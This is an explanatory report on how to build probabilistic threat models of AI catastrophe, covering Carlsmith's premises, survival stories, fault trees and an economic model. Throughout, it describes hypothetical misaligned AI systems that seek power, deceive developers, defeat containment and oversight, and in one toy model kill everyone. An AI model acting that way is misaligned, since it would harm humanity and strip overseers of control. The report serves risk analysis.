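# How to build minimal, extensible threat models of AI catastrophe

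## What a minimal threat model is

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about, from its causes to the outcome. In computer security, the term refers to the study of attackers and their routes into a system. Writers on AI safety use it more loosely. The harm may begin with a person who misuses an AI system, or with a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, in which case there need not be a human attacker. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Some authors keep the narrower sense. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls the general activity "risk modeling" and reserves "threat modeling" for cases with an adversary who means to cause harm. This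 report uses the broad sense.

A minimal threat model contains only the parts needed to answer its stated question. An extensible one can accommodate a new factor without changing what its existing parts mean. Authors define catastrophe differently. Some include far less severe events, but many mean an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Adam Bales, following Toby Ord, takes to be the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with human extinction as the standard example.

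### The development model and the risk model

*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides giving Rohin Shah's personal views, divides a threat model into a development model and a risk model. The development model describes how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), and the risk model describes how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. Shah uses "AGI" to mean any powerful AI system and deliberately leaves the level of power vague.

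He shows what each half contributes by removing the other. The old worry about a "utility maximiser", a system that scores every outcome on some scale and picks the plan that scores best, is a risk model. Such a system has reason to gather power and resources, and to keep itself running, whatever the scale measures. Remedies follow from this model, such as building systems that optimise only mildly or having them learn the right goal from human behaviour. But nobody can tell how likely the danger is, because the model doesn't explain how anyone would end up building a utility maximiser.

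Learning to predict text and learning by trial and error from rewards are both plausible routes to AGI. But without a risk model, we can't work out what would make the resulting system safer.

Shah's example combines the two halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example because of a pandemic. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have a large effect, but it no longer does what people want. With this example, Shah can answer both questions at least tentatively. He thinks it more likely than not that AGI arises in this way, and he can list remedies, such as deliberately searching during training for situations where the system generalises badly.

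Shah also requires the development model and the risk model to use the same notion of AGI. If the development model ends with a program that completes sentences and the risk model begins with a long-term planner, the argument doesn't explain how we get from one to the other. When he gave the slides, Shah thought the field had no compelling examples of threat models yet.

### From reactor safety to the 2022 review

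Breaking a disaster into steps is a much older practice than AI safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and in particular to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts split a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities using logical diagrams. Fault trees work backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and event trees work forwards from a first failure through the safety systems that may or may not work. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) later reviewed techniques from such industries and suggested how AI developers could use them. However, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the classical methods assume that engineers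 can specify most ways of failing in advance, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI in open-ended surroundings.

Work on AI catastrophe was more verbal. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* draws on sources that include papers, blog posts and shared documents, and that range from Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument of 2021 to several overviews from 2023. *Threat Model Literature Review*, published in November 2022 by Kenton, Shah and other safety researchers at DeepMind, summarises ten threat models and sets out the strengths and weaknesses of each, judged by how well it helps researchers generate and prioritise projects.

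The companion post, DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorts the ten models by technical cause and path to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, where the feedback on the training data is bad, so training rewards outputs that a competent and well-motivated AI would not have chosen. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the system remains competent in situations unlike its training but pursues a goal nobody intended. Eight of the models reach catastrophe through a misaligned system that seeks power, and five of those eight involve both causes. The other two reach it through the interaction of many systems that society depends on and cannot easily switch off. The reviewers found no model that combined this second path with goal misgeneralisation, and noted the gap.

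The group then assumed that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe and asked which threat model most likely describes how it happens. The answer used Shah's two halves. On the development side, companies scale up deep learning and fine-tune the systems with human feedback, and few further innovations are needed. On the risk side, a misaligned planner arises and seeks power, its developers fail to notice because it behaves deceptively, and important people do not understand the warning signs. The group did not assign a probability to any of this, and its question did not require one.

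*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023), written during an internship at EffiSciences, calls the classification inadequate because it blurs differences between the technical causes in some of the models. This dispute is about which distinctions to draw and does not affect the broad agreement on power-seeking.

### Structure, parameters and the base model

The consensus model is a list of claims in words. A much smaller model with three steps can show what numbers add. Its figures are invented for illustration.

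1. Developers deploy a misaligned system widely. Probability: 0.3.
2. Given step 1, the system gains power and nobody stops it. Probability: 0.2.
3. Given steps 1 and 2, the loss of control is irreversible. Probability: 0.5.

The second and third figures are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B in those cases where A has happened, or P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging the definition, and applying it twice, gives the rule for the whole chain:

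P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

So the model yields a 3% chance of catastrophe. Out of a thousand possible futures, developers deploy the misaligned system in 300, it gains power unchecked in 60 of those 300, and the loss is permanent in 30 of those 60.

The rule does not require the steps to be independent, but each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose someone asks an expert for the overall probability that a misaligned system gains power unchecked. In this model the correct answer is 0.06, since it happens in 60 of 1,000 futures. Using 0.06 as the second probability would give a total of 0.9%, because it would count the uncertainty about deployment twice.

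A model's structure is the set of events and quantities it contains and how they are connected. Here, the structure is the three events and their order. The three numbers it needs are its parameters. People can disagree with either the structure or the parameters. Someone who thinks developers would usually catch a rogue system can change 0.2 to 0.05. Someone who thinks a system might seize power inside the company that trained it, before any release, would need to change the structure, because it doesn't include that route. Raising one of the existing numbers to account for it would make that number's meaning unclear.

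By Shah's standard, this base model is thin. Its first step reduces the entire development model to one number and leaves out why developers would deploy such a system. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for.

### Minimal for which question?

Whether a model is minimal depends on its purpose as well as its length. "There is a 3% chance of AI catastrophe" is shorter than the base model and might be enough for someone who wants only a total. But it can't help a government choose between monitoring deployed systems and preparing ways to recover control, because it includes neither. The base model has one step too many for someone who asks only how likely a system is to gain power unchecked. Without the third step, it gives that probability as 6%.

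The 2022 review counts the same simplification as both a strength and a weakness in one of its ten models. The model, Shah's own, replaces the details of modern training with a crude search that alters a program at random, keeps the change if the program scores better, and repeats this many times. Shah claims that any realistic route to AGI will have much the same safety properties as this search. The reviewers list the simplification as a strength because the model still applies if the favoured way of building AI changes. They list it as a weakness because the missing training details make it harder to judge how likely the threat is with current technology. These verdicts are compatible because the details are needed to judge that likelihood, but not to work out which remedies would work across many kinds of AI.

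Detail also has drawbacks. DeepMind's group kept its consensus model fairly general because a more specific one is more likely to distract from the essential points and more likely to be wrong. The risk of being wrong grows because adding a condition to a story can never make it more probable.

A model that starts small will usually need to grow, so it should be extensible. Step 2 of the base model combines two events. An analyst who wants to study monitoring can separate them, assigning 0.4 to the system gaining power and 0.5 to nobody stopping it once it has. The product is still 0.2, the total is still 3%, and the meanings of steps 1 and 3 don't change. If step 2 had a label like "things go badly wrong", the analyst would have no clear way to split it.

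### What such a model is for

The first use is to find out where people disagree. Suppose a second analyst gives the three steps 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. Her total is also 3%, but her views are quite different from the first analyst's. She expects developers to deploy misaligned systems more often than not, and is more confident that people can stop those systems. *Threat Model Literature Review* says that the separate claims in Carlsmith's argument help to identify points of disagreement.

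The second use is to rank protective measures. In a chain of this kind, a measure lowers the total by the same proportion as it lowers its step. Reducing step 2 from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the total, to 1.5%, while taking the same 0.1 off step 3, from 0.5 to 0.4, reduces it only to 2.4%. An analyst who is unsure of the overall risk can still make this comparison if the structure is roughly right and each measure affects only its own step.

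Researchers also use threat models to decide what to work on, which was DeepMind's stated purpose. The empty place in its classification marks a model that someone could write. The reviewers praised a model by Richard Ngo for describing a specific deep learning system, because experimenters can work on it directly.

None of this supplies the numbers. Touzet and colleagues complain that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring what AI models can do, and they insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, never its output. A test of hacking skill might inform step 2 of the base model, but estimating how often that step would occur also requires an account of who deploys the system and who is watching. A threat model also can't reveal routes to catastrophe that its author left out. Its form can even bias the total. The reviewers suspected that lists of claims lower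 the estimate, because people seldom feel sure enough of any one claim to put it near 100%.

### Two complaints

People who want numbers complain that verbal arguments hide their assumptions, and the 2022 review offers plenty of support for this complaint. The reviewers found that one well-known story, in which a cascade of automated systems fails, describes the systems and their failures too vaguely for anyone to judge how likely it is. They also found no clear justification for the order of the three training phases in another story. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that narrative analyses leave uncertainty implicit, which makes them hard to use for setting priorities or comparing policies.

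Critics of formal models object that an author can make one produce any answer they like. This worry is also serious, and it applies to the base model. Inputs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 give 16%, while inputs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.3%. None of these inputs looks absurd, yet the first result is more than fifty times the second.

The second complaint is a good reason to distrust the total, but a much weaker reason to go back to prose, because someone arguing in prose has all the same freedom and readers have a harder time seeing where it was used. With the base model, a sceptic can at least point to the 0.4 and ask for the evidence. Choices of structure are harder to spot, because a route missing from the model has no number to question. Touzet and colleagues want both scenarios and estimates for related reasons. They think estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk, and that scenarios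 alone cannot support real trade-offs.

### Rules that ask for a model

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of analysis before anyone has settled how to do it. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with its AI Act, and one chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling the risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and estimating its probability and severity. The glossary defines risk modelling, often called threat modelling, as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, but does not specify a method. The estimate can be anything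 from the word "moderate" to a numerical range of probabilities for a range of damage in euros.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, similarly lets developers choose how to analyze the way a model's capabilities could lead to a catastrophe. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach assessing catastrophic risk, along with summaries of the results. The law covers certain kinds of single incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in property damage, a far lower threshold than human extinction.

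The gap remains in practice. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that at a meeting in March 2026, the European Commission was still discussing with the Code's signatories how companies should forecast when their future systems will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. In their write-up of an expert workshop on the subject, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

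## Choosing the question, the outcome and the starting structure

Before asking experts for probabilities, someone building a risk model has to settle which decision it should inform, what counts as catastrophe, how far ahead to look, and what to assume about how people will respond when things start to go wrong. Each choice changes what the model has to contain. If a company that must give a regulator a risk model, and has no agreed method to follow, asked for probabilities first, the experts would have to guess what the probabilities were for.

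### Four choices before any number

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict the open release of powerful AI models. In the base model, a restriction can only help, because nothing gets worse when fewer people have access. If it lowers the chance of wide deployment from 0.3 to 0.2, the total risk falls from 3% to 2%. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about possible disasters, points out that measures against one scenario can make another worse. Some dangers are reasons to control models and research more tightly, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread AI more widely. The government therefore needs a second pathway (a complete causal route to the outcome), in which a small group uses AI to seize control. If that pathway carries a 1% risk today and 3% under the restriction, the combined risk rises from 4% to 5%, ignoring any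 overlap between the pathways. With the base model alone, the government would have chosen the wrong policy. The base model is better suited to choosing between monitoring deployed systems and preparing to recover control, because both measures mainly affect steps it already includes.

Writers also disagree about what counts as catastrophe, including whether it covers a future in which AI systems permanently hold political power, nobody chose this, and people still run their private lives much as they like. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts 95% on the claim that permanently and unintentionally disempowering nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, would not count such a future, because their definition covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years,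 and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a mere loss of political control. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, decline to define catastrophe, but they assume, without endorsing the view, that it is not catastrophic in itself for humanity to lose control of its own destiny.

The base model follows Carlsmith here, since it ends with an irreversible loss of control. An analyst who cares only about extinction needs a fourth step. If she thinks extinction would follow such a loss with probability 0.3, her total is 0.9%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise analyses extinction separately from the collapse of civilisation. An analyst who uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries can drop step 3. However, she will need to add pathways, because a person could cross that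 threshold by misusing an AI system that is not misaligned.

The time horizon matters just as much. Carlsmith asks about catastrophe by 2070, so that he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether his claims come true. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, which would matter a great deal to Carlsmith's question, but Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles matter less over millennia. A ban on dangerous research would also have to last for millennia, so they look for one that nobody would gain by breaking. Even a small constant risk of 0.1% a year accumulates to about 5% over 50 years and about 95% over 3,000. The base model, which has had no date until now, will use a horizon of 2050.

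Finally, threat models differ in how they treat the human response. Carlsmith builds it into his premises. He expects smaller failures to serve as warnings and thinks they could lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, so he lowers his later probabilities. Barrett and Baum include restrictions on the AI itself among their possible interventions, but leave out containment by the rest of society. The base model includes the response in the words "nobody stops it". Step 2 was split earlier into a 0.4 probability that the system gains power and a 0.5 probability that nobody stops it. An analyst who assumed no human response would replace the 0.5 with 1, doubling the total to 6%.

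### The chain

After fixing the question, the analyst can choose a structure. The best-known chain model is Carlsmith's, which concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. Each premise below is conditional on the ones before it.

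1. By 2070, it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them. 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. 65%.
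5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe. 95%.

The product is 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios involving power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises.

The list makes it easy to see what he is unsure about. He is unsure about premise 2, for instance, because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them being an APS system. He is unsure about premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the end of human control. Readers can also change one premise without changing the rest. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can change 65% to 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%.

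In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note gives only the new total. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 80% would be enough to explain the increase. The first change would mean that building safe systems was harder than he had thought, and the second that society was worse at containing dangerous ones. A government would want to know which premises he had changed, and a chain of premises is supposed to preserve that information.

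The totals are also uncertain. Carlsmith got about 1% when he used low guesses for every premise and about 40% when he used high ones, and he reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The chain also covers only some of the worrying futures. Even without strong incentives, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith gives these examples and concludes that his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. He also leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people.

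His chain doesn't match the base model step for step. Premises 1 to 3 and the deployment in premise 4 correspond to step 1, and the power-seeking in premises 4 and 5 corresponds to step 2. But premise 5 also includes the word "permanently", which corresponds to step 3, and premise 6 has no counterpart because irreversible loss of control is already the catastrophe in the base model.

### Survival stories

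Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems arise, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

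One success is enough, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the four stories:

P(catastrophe) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

They compare it to tossing four biased coins in turn, where everyone survives if at least one lands heads. They work out the total for five imaginary forecasters rather than commit to one set of biases. Each figure in the middle columns is the chance that a story succeeds, given that the stories to its left have failed.

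| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable, and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. They also show that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us must still give alignment and oversight together a 75% chance in the remaining cases to get the risk down to 5%.

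Mathematically, this is still a chain of events, but the events are failures of safety. Their probabilities multiply by the same rule. Carlsmith's appendix restates his own premises this way. His 65% chance that APS systems become feasible becomes a 35% chance of escape, and so on down the list, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe comes out at about 95%, as it should. The difference is that Carlsmith lists what one kind of disaster requires, while Cappelen and colleagues try to list every main way of avoiding disaster.

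Their list is useful for comparing safety strategies because each story supports a different one. The alignment story supports treating AI systems well, perhaps even giving them rights, so that they have less reason to fight us. The oversight story supports building better tools for catching dangerous systems. The cultural plateau story has the more uncomfortable implication that preventing a small disaster can make a ban on AI research less likely. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

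In this scenario, work that improves oversight makes a ban less likely. For the moderate optimist, if preventing accidents raises the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 60% but lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 30%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 7%. These figures are invented, but an analyst who treated the four layers as independent would miss the effect they illustrate. Cappelen and colleagues want safety researchers to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens, but they do not say that people should let accidents happen.

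The list may be incomplete. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a world with many superhuman AI systems that hold one another back. Humanity survives even though AI has not plateaued, most of the systems are misaligned, and people are not overseeing them. Cappelen and colleagues had classified this case as oversight. Dung replies that this achieves little unless the forecaster had the case in mind when she estimated the probability of oversight. He doesn't think a fifth story called "everything else" would help either, because we cannot estimate the probability of a set of scenarios when we have no idea what is in it.

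Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, since leaving out a route to safety makes the estimate too high. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle and are willing to add the many-AI world as a fifth story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the method to listing the reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

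This analogy is weak because we have all seen friends miss parties and know the usual excuses, whereas nobody has seen a species survive the arrival of superhuman AI, so we don't know the usual ways of surviving it. The overestimate may well be small, but we have no experience that would show this.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A chain has only one way of combining events, which is to require them all. A fault tree, with the disaster at the top and its causes underneath, has more, because logic gates join the layers. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do, so the analyst multiplies conditional probabilities as before. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough, and the rule for two events is:

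P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction avoids double-counting futures in which both events happen. If two independent projects each have a 0.3 chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51. The chance that both succeed is 0.09, so choosing the wrong gate would change the estimate more than fivefold.

Barrett and Baum's tree concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that improves itself, or builds better successors, until it could dominate the world. At the top of the tree, catastrophe requires both that a superintelligence gains this decisive advantage and that it acts unsafely. Each half splits into three conditions. Gaining the advantage requires that superintelligence is achievable by self-improvement, that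 someone creates a seed AI, and that containment fails. Acting unsafely requires that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, that the AI does not make its own goals safe, and that nothing deters it.

In the containment branch, developers might prevent the seed AI from improving itself past a certain point. If that fails, they might still confine the system, for example by letting it only answer questions. Other AI systems might restrain it, if they are willing and able. People might also enhance their own abilities enough to keep up, if the technology arrives in time. Where any one of these measures would be enough, containment fails only if they all fail, so an AND gate joins them. If confinement fails with probability 0.7, and restraint by other AIs fails with probability 0.6 given that confinement has failed, both fail with probability 0.42.

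Barrett and Baum attach possible interventions to the tree with arrows, a convention they take from influence diagrams, which show how decisions affect uncertain events. This is an advantage over a chain. Human enhancement, for instance, might help with containment, but they note that enhanced humans might also create an unsafe superintelligence. The analyst can draw one arrow from human enhancement to containment and another to the creation of the seed AI.

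The tree's top three layers contain no OR gates, so they amount to a chain of six conditions, much like Carlsmith's. Two of the conditions overlap, which makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. Suppose an analyst gives 0.5 to superintelligence being achievable by self-improvement, and 0.3 to someone creating a seed AI capable of it. Nobody can build something impossible, so the 0.3 already includes the doubt about feasibility, and multiplying the two to get 0.15 would be a mistake. The conditional probability she needs is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Barrett and Baum avoid the problem by treating each condition as true or false, because they consider many of the probabilities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

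### An economic model of motive

None of these structures explains why a powerful AI would attack people. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* tries to do so with a textbook model of trade. It responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had complained that twenty years of serious discussion had not produced a single model. (Barrett and Baum's tree was already in print, though Cowen may have wanted equations.)

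The economy contains n consumers and m goods. Consumer i starts with an amount e_ij of each good j, and every one of these amounts is positive. More of any good always makes a consumer better off. Nobody produces anything. Given a price p_j for each good, consumer i chooses the amounts x_ij that he likes best among those he can afford:

Σ_j p_j x_ij ≤ Σ_j p_j e_ij

In the standard model, markets clear when the consumers together want exactly the goods that exist. The post then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI and gives it the extra option of killing all the other consumers and taking their goods before anyone trades.

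The theorem is that an equilibrium always exists in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is that if the AI kills everyone, it consumes everything in the economy, and trade cannot give it more of any good than that. Suppose the economy has ten loaves of bread and ten bars of steel, and the AI starts with four loaves and six bars. Trade can give it a mixture it prefers to its starting one, but the other consumers will keep some of the bread or steel. If it kills them, it gets all ten loaves and all ten bars.

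The post allows for a tie between killing and sparing the other consumers when the AI would get everything it wants anyway. This cannot happen under the stated assumptions, because the AI always wants more and the other consumers always start with something to spend. The AI therefore strictly prefers to kill them. An AI that could be satisfied would need a different kind of utility function, which the post discusses as a hopeful approach to safety.

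The result follows directly from the assumptions, and the post says that adding the option to kill feels almost like cheating. In the model, the AI loses nothing by attacking, and the attack always works. If an attack could fail, and trade were worth 6 to the AI, seizing everything 10 and a failed attack 0, the AI would attack only if its chance of success were above 60%. The result also depends on the absence of production. A commenter on the post asks what happens if living people can make things the AI wants. If their future output is worth another 5, trade is worth 11, and the AI does better by sparing them even when an attack is certain to succeed.

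So the model supports the narrow claim that an AI will kill everyone if it cares only about its own goods, can kill them without giving up any of those goods, and loses nothing by their absence. The post considers the objections that AI won't have the power, that developers will choose safer goals, and that current language models don't maximise a utility function. In a chain, each of these would be a separate step. The economic model could inform part of step 2 in the base model, where the system tries to gain power, but it doesn't cover whether the attempt succeeds.

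### Writing a verbal case as a chain

A short case for catastrophe, written for general readers in February 2026, has four steps. First, technology companies are building AI that will surpass people at nearly every task that matters to an economy or an army. Second, much of this AI will pursue goals in the real world. Third, we cannot specify what these systems will want or verify what they will do, so we can only shape them and hope the shaping holds. Fourth, this can end very badly.

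The first three steps can go straight into a chain. The fourth cannot, because "can end badly" isn't an event that happens or fails to happen. The third needs care as well. From the fact that nobody can guarantee the shaping will hold, it doesn't follow that it won't. To reach a catastrophe, the chain needs at least three more steps:

4. The shaping fails, so that some systems have goals which conflict seriously with ours.
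5. These systems get enough access to act on their goals, and neither people nor other AIs stop them.
6. The damage is permanent.

The original text covers all of this only in passing, including the possibilities that patchwork safety methods might work well enough and that governments might agree to slow down. These points are not among its four steps, but they matter more than the steps it lists. Suppose a reader gives each of the first three steps a probability of 90%, for a product of 73%. If she also gives each of the three added steps 90%, the total is 53%. If she instead gives them 50%, 40% and 50%, the total is 7%. Two people could therefore agree on nearly everything in the written case and still disagree about whether catastrophe is more likely than not.

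This is fine if the aim is only to show that the danger deserves attention. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is deliberately even shorter. It has two premises: AI will probably bring extremely rapid change, and such change is hard to steer. It concludes only that the result could be terrible for humanity, and explicitly makes no claim about how likely that is. It draws some general advice from this, such as preserving peace and the rule of law. But a government could accept the argument and the advice and still not know whether to spend money on monitoring or recovery.

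### How the framing changes the estimate

Suppose a forecaster considers six steps that lead to catastrophe and gives each a probability of 0.6. Multiplying these gives a 4.7% chance of catastrophe. Suppose she then considers four routes to safety and gives each a 0.8 probability of failing. Multiplying these gives 41%, almost nine times the first result, though neither set of answers looks extreme. To reach 41% with six steps, she would have needed to give each a probability of about 0.86.

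Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that chains like Carlsmith's lead people to estimates that are too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5%, but called that number much too low. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Soares thinks humanity will survive only if several things go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that builds AGI has to be capable of handling it safely, and there has to be a workable plan for using it to prevent others from destroying the world. In his view, people wrongly assume that catastrophe would take a long run of bad luck.

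*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the contrast in terms of logic. Carlsmith's catastrophe requires all of his conditions, whereas in Soares's model any one of several conditions is enough. The choice of structure greatly affects the risk estimate. Suppose there are four safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working whether or not the earlier ones worked. The risk is 6.25%, the moderate optimist's figure, if one working safeguard is enough to save us, and 93.75% if we need all four.

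This dispute is mostly about the world, not about framing. Soares would say that solving alignment doesn't save us if a careless company can ignore the solution. Cappelen and colleagues can say that it does, but only because they define alignment so that it succeeds when powerful systems in general leave humanity alone, and continue to do so for thousands of years. Their alignment story therefore includes everything Soares demands. A forecaster who gives alignment a 50% chance because she expects a technical breakthrough has answered a much easier question than the one Cappelen and colleagues pose.

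Another complaint is that an author can lower the total probability just by splitting the story into more steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and DeepMind's reviewers had the same suspicion about lists of claims. People also find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened when judging a later one. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems.

The standard reply is that correctly conditioned steps avoid these problems, because splitting a step correctly never lowers the total probability. Suppose an event has probability 0.6, and an analyst splits it into two parts. The two new numbers must multiply to 0.6, as 0.75 and 0.8 do. If she assigns 0.6 to each part and gets 0.36, then at least one of those numbers or the original 0.6 is wrong.

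The reply is arithmetically correct, but the complaint is about how people actually estimate. Knowing the rules of probability doesn't make them good at imagining a world in which four strange things have already happened. Conditioning also doesn't include pathways the argument left out. Carlsmith points out that merging steps has the opposite danger, because a short argument can hide how many things have to happen.

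Carlsmith checked his own estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The unrounded product is 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% from the six-premise version. It should be at least as high, because the shorter version drops the requirement for strong incentives and so covers every future that the longer one covers, plus some others. The gap is tiny, and Carlsmith warns that small differences are noise, but it shows that a careful author can contradict himself slightly without noticing, and that writing the argument twice can reveal it. The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence, because Carlsmith wrote both and already knew his first answer when he wrote the second. He doubts that the exercise does much to remove bias.

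Dung uses two framings in a better way, to bound the probability of catastrophe. A chain that leaves out some pathways to catastrophe gives a lower bound, and a list of ways to survive that leaves some out gives an upper bound. On this reading, the forecaster's 4.7% and 41% are the ends of a range, provided that her individual numbers are sound. Two such bounds conflict only when the lower one is above the upper one. For example, someone who accepts Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% by 2070 can't easily accept the moderate optimist's 6.25% over thousands of years. Those two estimates use different definitions of catastrophe, which might explain part of the gap, but if the definitions matched, at least one of the estimates would have to change.

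### A rule for choosing

The structure should depend on what is enough to cause the outcome and what the decision-maker can change. A chain is enough when the argument is about one pathway and every event in it is necessary. A survival list is useful for deciding which of several safeguards to strengthen when any one of them could prevent the catastrophe, because it shows those safeguards. A fault tree is needed when there are several sufficient pathways, or when a measure affects more than one of them. An economic model is worth building when people disagree about what an AI would have reason to do.

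Before adding numbers, the analyst should state the model's structure in one sentence and then state the inverse. In the base model, catastrophe happens if developers widely deploy a misaligned system, nobody stops it from gaining power, and the loss of control is irreversible. The inverse is that we are safe if any one of these fails to happen. Anyone who worries that a system could seize power before release will reject that claim. They need either an OR gate with a second pathway under it or a narrower question about deployed systems only. A government comparing ways to monitor and recover from deployed systems can ask the narrower question and keep the base model's chain of conditions.

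## Deciding what to leave out

The base model leaves out rival AI systems, emergency shutdowns, help from other countries and many other factors that might matter. To decide whether a factor belongs in the model, an analyst can ask whether the argument still makes sense without it, what reason she has for omitting it, and whether including it could change the decision. She should ask in that order, because a factor can be essential to an argument and still have no effect on the total.

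### What the argument needs

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) offers a method for finding the parts a model needs. In its example, Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss. He argues that the rocket is pointing directly at where the Moon is now, that the Moon will move, and that the rocket is too slow to get there first.

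They agree to settle the matter with a formal model. A realistic one might need mathematics that neither of them understands, but they only want to evaluate Bob's argument. They derive a requirement from each part of it. The model must represent the direction of the Moon and the direction the rocket points. The Moon's position must change over time, and the model must include the time the rocket takes to reach where the Moon used to be.

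A model with a stationary Moon fails, however accurate it is in other ways. A crude sketch with a moving Moon meets all three requirements despite its inaccuracy. It still can't settle the argument, because it leaves out the Moon's diameter, and a wide enough Moon might be in the rocket's path. So the method can rule out bad models but can't guarantee a good one. The method also depends on how carefully Bob states his case. If he had said only that the Moon moves, Alice would have had one requirement instead of three.

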